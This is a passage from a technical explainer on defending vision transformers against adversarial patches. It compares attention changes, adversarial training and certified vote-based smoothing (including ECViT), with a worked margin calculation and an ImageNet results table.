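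The gain from changing attention is smaller when the starting method is stronger, falling on CIFAR-10 from 3.5 points over PGD training to 1.7 over TRADES with AWP. Methods that don't change attention can improve robustness as much. *S2O* (2026), which uses statistics of the model's weights during adversarial training, raised AutoAttack accuracy on Imagenette by 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-small. Training data matters more than either kind of change. The recipe of Mo and colleagues gives about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in their own tests and 55.0% in Jain and Dutta's, where training was longer and included generated images.

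Gains this small can also disappear under a better attack. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is the first-ranked network with an added filtering step. Under AutoAttack, the step appears to raise robust accuracy by 1.6 points, but an attack that works around the step's unhelpful gradients shows that it lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. Jain and Dutta tested their models with both AAS and AutoAttack, and AutoAttack was stronger. An attack with a loss function that targets the attention logits would be a useful further test.

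### How a vote certifies an image

Adversarial training can include patches, but it does not prove that no patch will work. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, obtain a proof by classifying many views of the image that each show only a small part of it. They build on derandomised smoothing, a method that earlier researchers had used with convolutional networks. For a 224×224-pixel image it works as follows:

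1. Make 224 views, one for each possible starting column. Each view shows a vertical strip *b* pixels wide and blanks out the rest. A strip that runs off the right edge continues at the left.
2. Classify every view separately, which gives one vote per view.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Suppose the attacker controls a patch *m* pixels wide. A strip touches the patch if it starts anywhere from b − 1 columns before the patch's first column up to the patch's last column. The number of views that can contain part of the patch is therefore at most

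$$\Delta=m+b-1$$

In the worst case the attacker decides all Δ of these votes. Moving one vote from the leading class to the runner-up shrinks the lead by 2, because one class loses a vote and the other gains it. The lead can thus shrink by at most 2Δ, and no patch of this size can change the answer if

$$n_c>\max_{c'\neq c}n_{c'}+2\Delta$$

where n_c is the number of votes for the leading class *c*. An image counts towards certified accuracy if the answer is correct and the inequality holds.

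For a 32×32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image, and strips 19 pixels wide, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If 150 views vote "dog", 40 vote "cat" and 34 vote for other classes, the lead is 110 and the answer is certified. Even if the attacker moves 50 votes from dog to cat, dog still wins by 100 to 90. If dog had 140 votes and cat had 45, cat would win by 95 to 90 after the same attack. The image would not be certified, although a patch that achieves this may not exist.

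In this setting, a class with at least 163 of the 224 votes is always certified, and one with fewer than 102 never is. Between those numbers, certification depends on how the other classes share the remaining votes. If the patch is more than 93 pixels wide, 2Δ is at least 224, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

### Removing the patch instead of weakening it

In the worked example, at least 174 of the 224 views contain no pixel of the patch, so the attack cannot change any layer's output on those views. Raising the temperature or capping attention weights only reduces the patch's share of attention, and later layers can amplify what gets through. In the remaining views, at most 50, the patch can capture all the attention without affecting the proof, which already counts those votes as lost.

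Transformers suit this method because they can drop the blank tokens, whereas a convolutional network has to process the blank area too. A 19-pixel strip overlaps two or three of the 14 token columns, so the model processes only 28 or 42 of the 196 image tokens. Dropping the others barely changes accuracy on the strips and saves most of the computation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, use the same margin but restrict attention to tokens within one strip. The model can then process several separate strips in one pass, so 37-pixel strips need 37 passes instead of 224. This change to attention supports a proof because the weight between tokens in different strips is exactly 0. They also train their model, ECViT, in stages on narrower and narrower parts of the image. It learns to reconstruct the area around these parts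 as well as to predict the image's class.

The table shows ImageNet results. Patches of 1%, 2% and 3% are 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide. The time is for 1,024 images.

| Model | Strip width | Clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT-B | – | 81.8% | – | – | – | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 with voting | 19 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
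| ViT-S with voting | 19 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B with voting | 19 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B with voting | 37 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% | 31.4% | 3.2 |
| ECViT-B | 19 | 73.5% | 46.8% | 40.7% | 36.3% | 16.6 |
| ECViT-B | 37 | 78.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 37.3% | 40.5 |

Wider strips raise clean accuracy because each view shows more of the object. They also raise the required margin, but the more accurate votes largely offset this. Using only every tenth strip cuts the time to about three times that of an ordinary ViT-B, but lowers certified accuracy by 1.4 points for a 2% patch and 6.9 points for a 1% patch. With so few strips, both patch sizes count as touching five of them, which would explain why the two certified accuracies are the same.

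Chen and colleagues report that ECViT-B certifies about 10 points more than an ordinary ViT-B in the same vote. But their version of that baseline certified only 31.9% for a 2% patch with 37-pixel strips, while Salman and colleagues got 38.2%. Against the stronger baseline, the improvement is 3.5 points. The running times also come from different set-ups, so the table can't show exactly how much faster ECViT is. Both sets of results date from 2022, so a designer should look for newer certificates before using them as the benchmark.

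The required margin depends on the patch's width, not its area. A patch 64 pixels wide and 16 high has the same area as the 32×32 patch but requires a lead of more than 164 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide and as tall as the image requires a lead of more than 100, the same as the 32×32 patch. Two 32-pixel patches far apart can touch 100 views, so the lead must exceed 200, and three such patches make a certificate impossible. A bounded perturbation touches every view, so the vote gives no protection against it. Salman and colleagues add that clean accuracy may suffer when the evidence for a class lies in one small region, because most strips will miss it.

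### Where an attention change fits

An attention change cannot replace adversarial training against bounded perturbations of 4 to 8 levels. On CIFAR-100, every model trained with JaSMin, the penalty on the softmax Jacobian, fell below 4% accuracy under AutoAttack at only 2 levels. The adversarially trained ViT-L/2 keeps 44.1% at 8 levels. Attention scaling is a reasonable addition to adversarial training because it needs almost no extra compute and may add a point or two of accuracy under attack. Generated training images are likely to add more, if longer training is feasible.

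When a wrong answer would be serious, an attention change cannot replace voting as the defence against a single patch covering up to about 3% of an image. Lovisotto and colleagues' attack used a 16×16 patch to reduce an ordinary ViT-B to 0.1% accuracy. Any such patch fits inside a 23×23 one, so the voting ViT-B with 19-pixel strips has a certified accuracy of at least 43.8% against it. An attention defence would have to stay above that under strong adaptive attacks, and even then its measured accuracy would only be an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. STRAP-ViT's published accuracies are much higher, but the patches in those tests were not designed to evade it.

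Attention changes make more sense where voting is too slow or does not apply. If an application cannot run with triple the running time, an unproven defence that adds almost none may be acceptable. The two certificates above cover only whole-image classification, so segmentation models need another defence, and the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM) has at least been tested against several strong attacks on them. Large patches are difficult for both approaches. ECViT-B certifies only about 17% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 10% of the picture, and RAM also helps less as the patch grows.

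A designer can also change the attention inside the voting model. The proof does not depend on how the model classifies a strip, so it still holds with a temperature or a ceiling. Certified accuracy improves only if the change makes the model better at recognising clean strips, but a ceiling might also keep some votes correct in the views that contain the patch, which would help images without a certificate. If a randomised attention step uses new random numbers in each run, even views without the patch can change their votes, so a lead measured in one run proves nothing about the next. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the proof, even if the attacker knows them.
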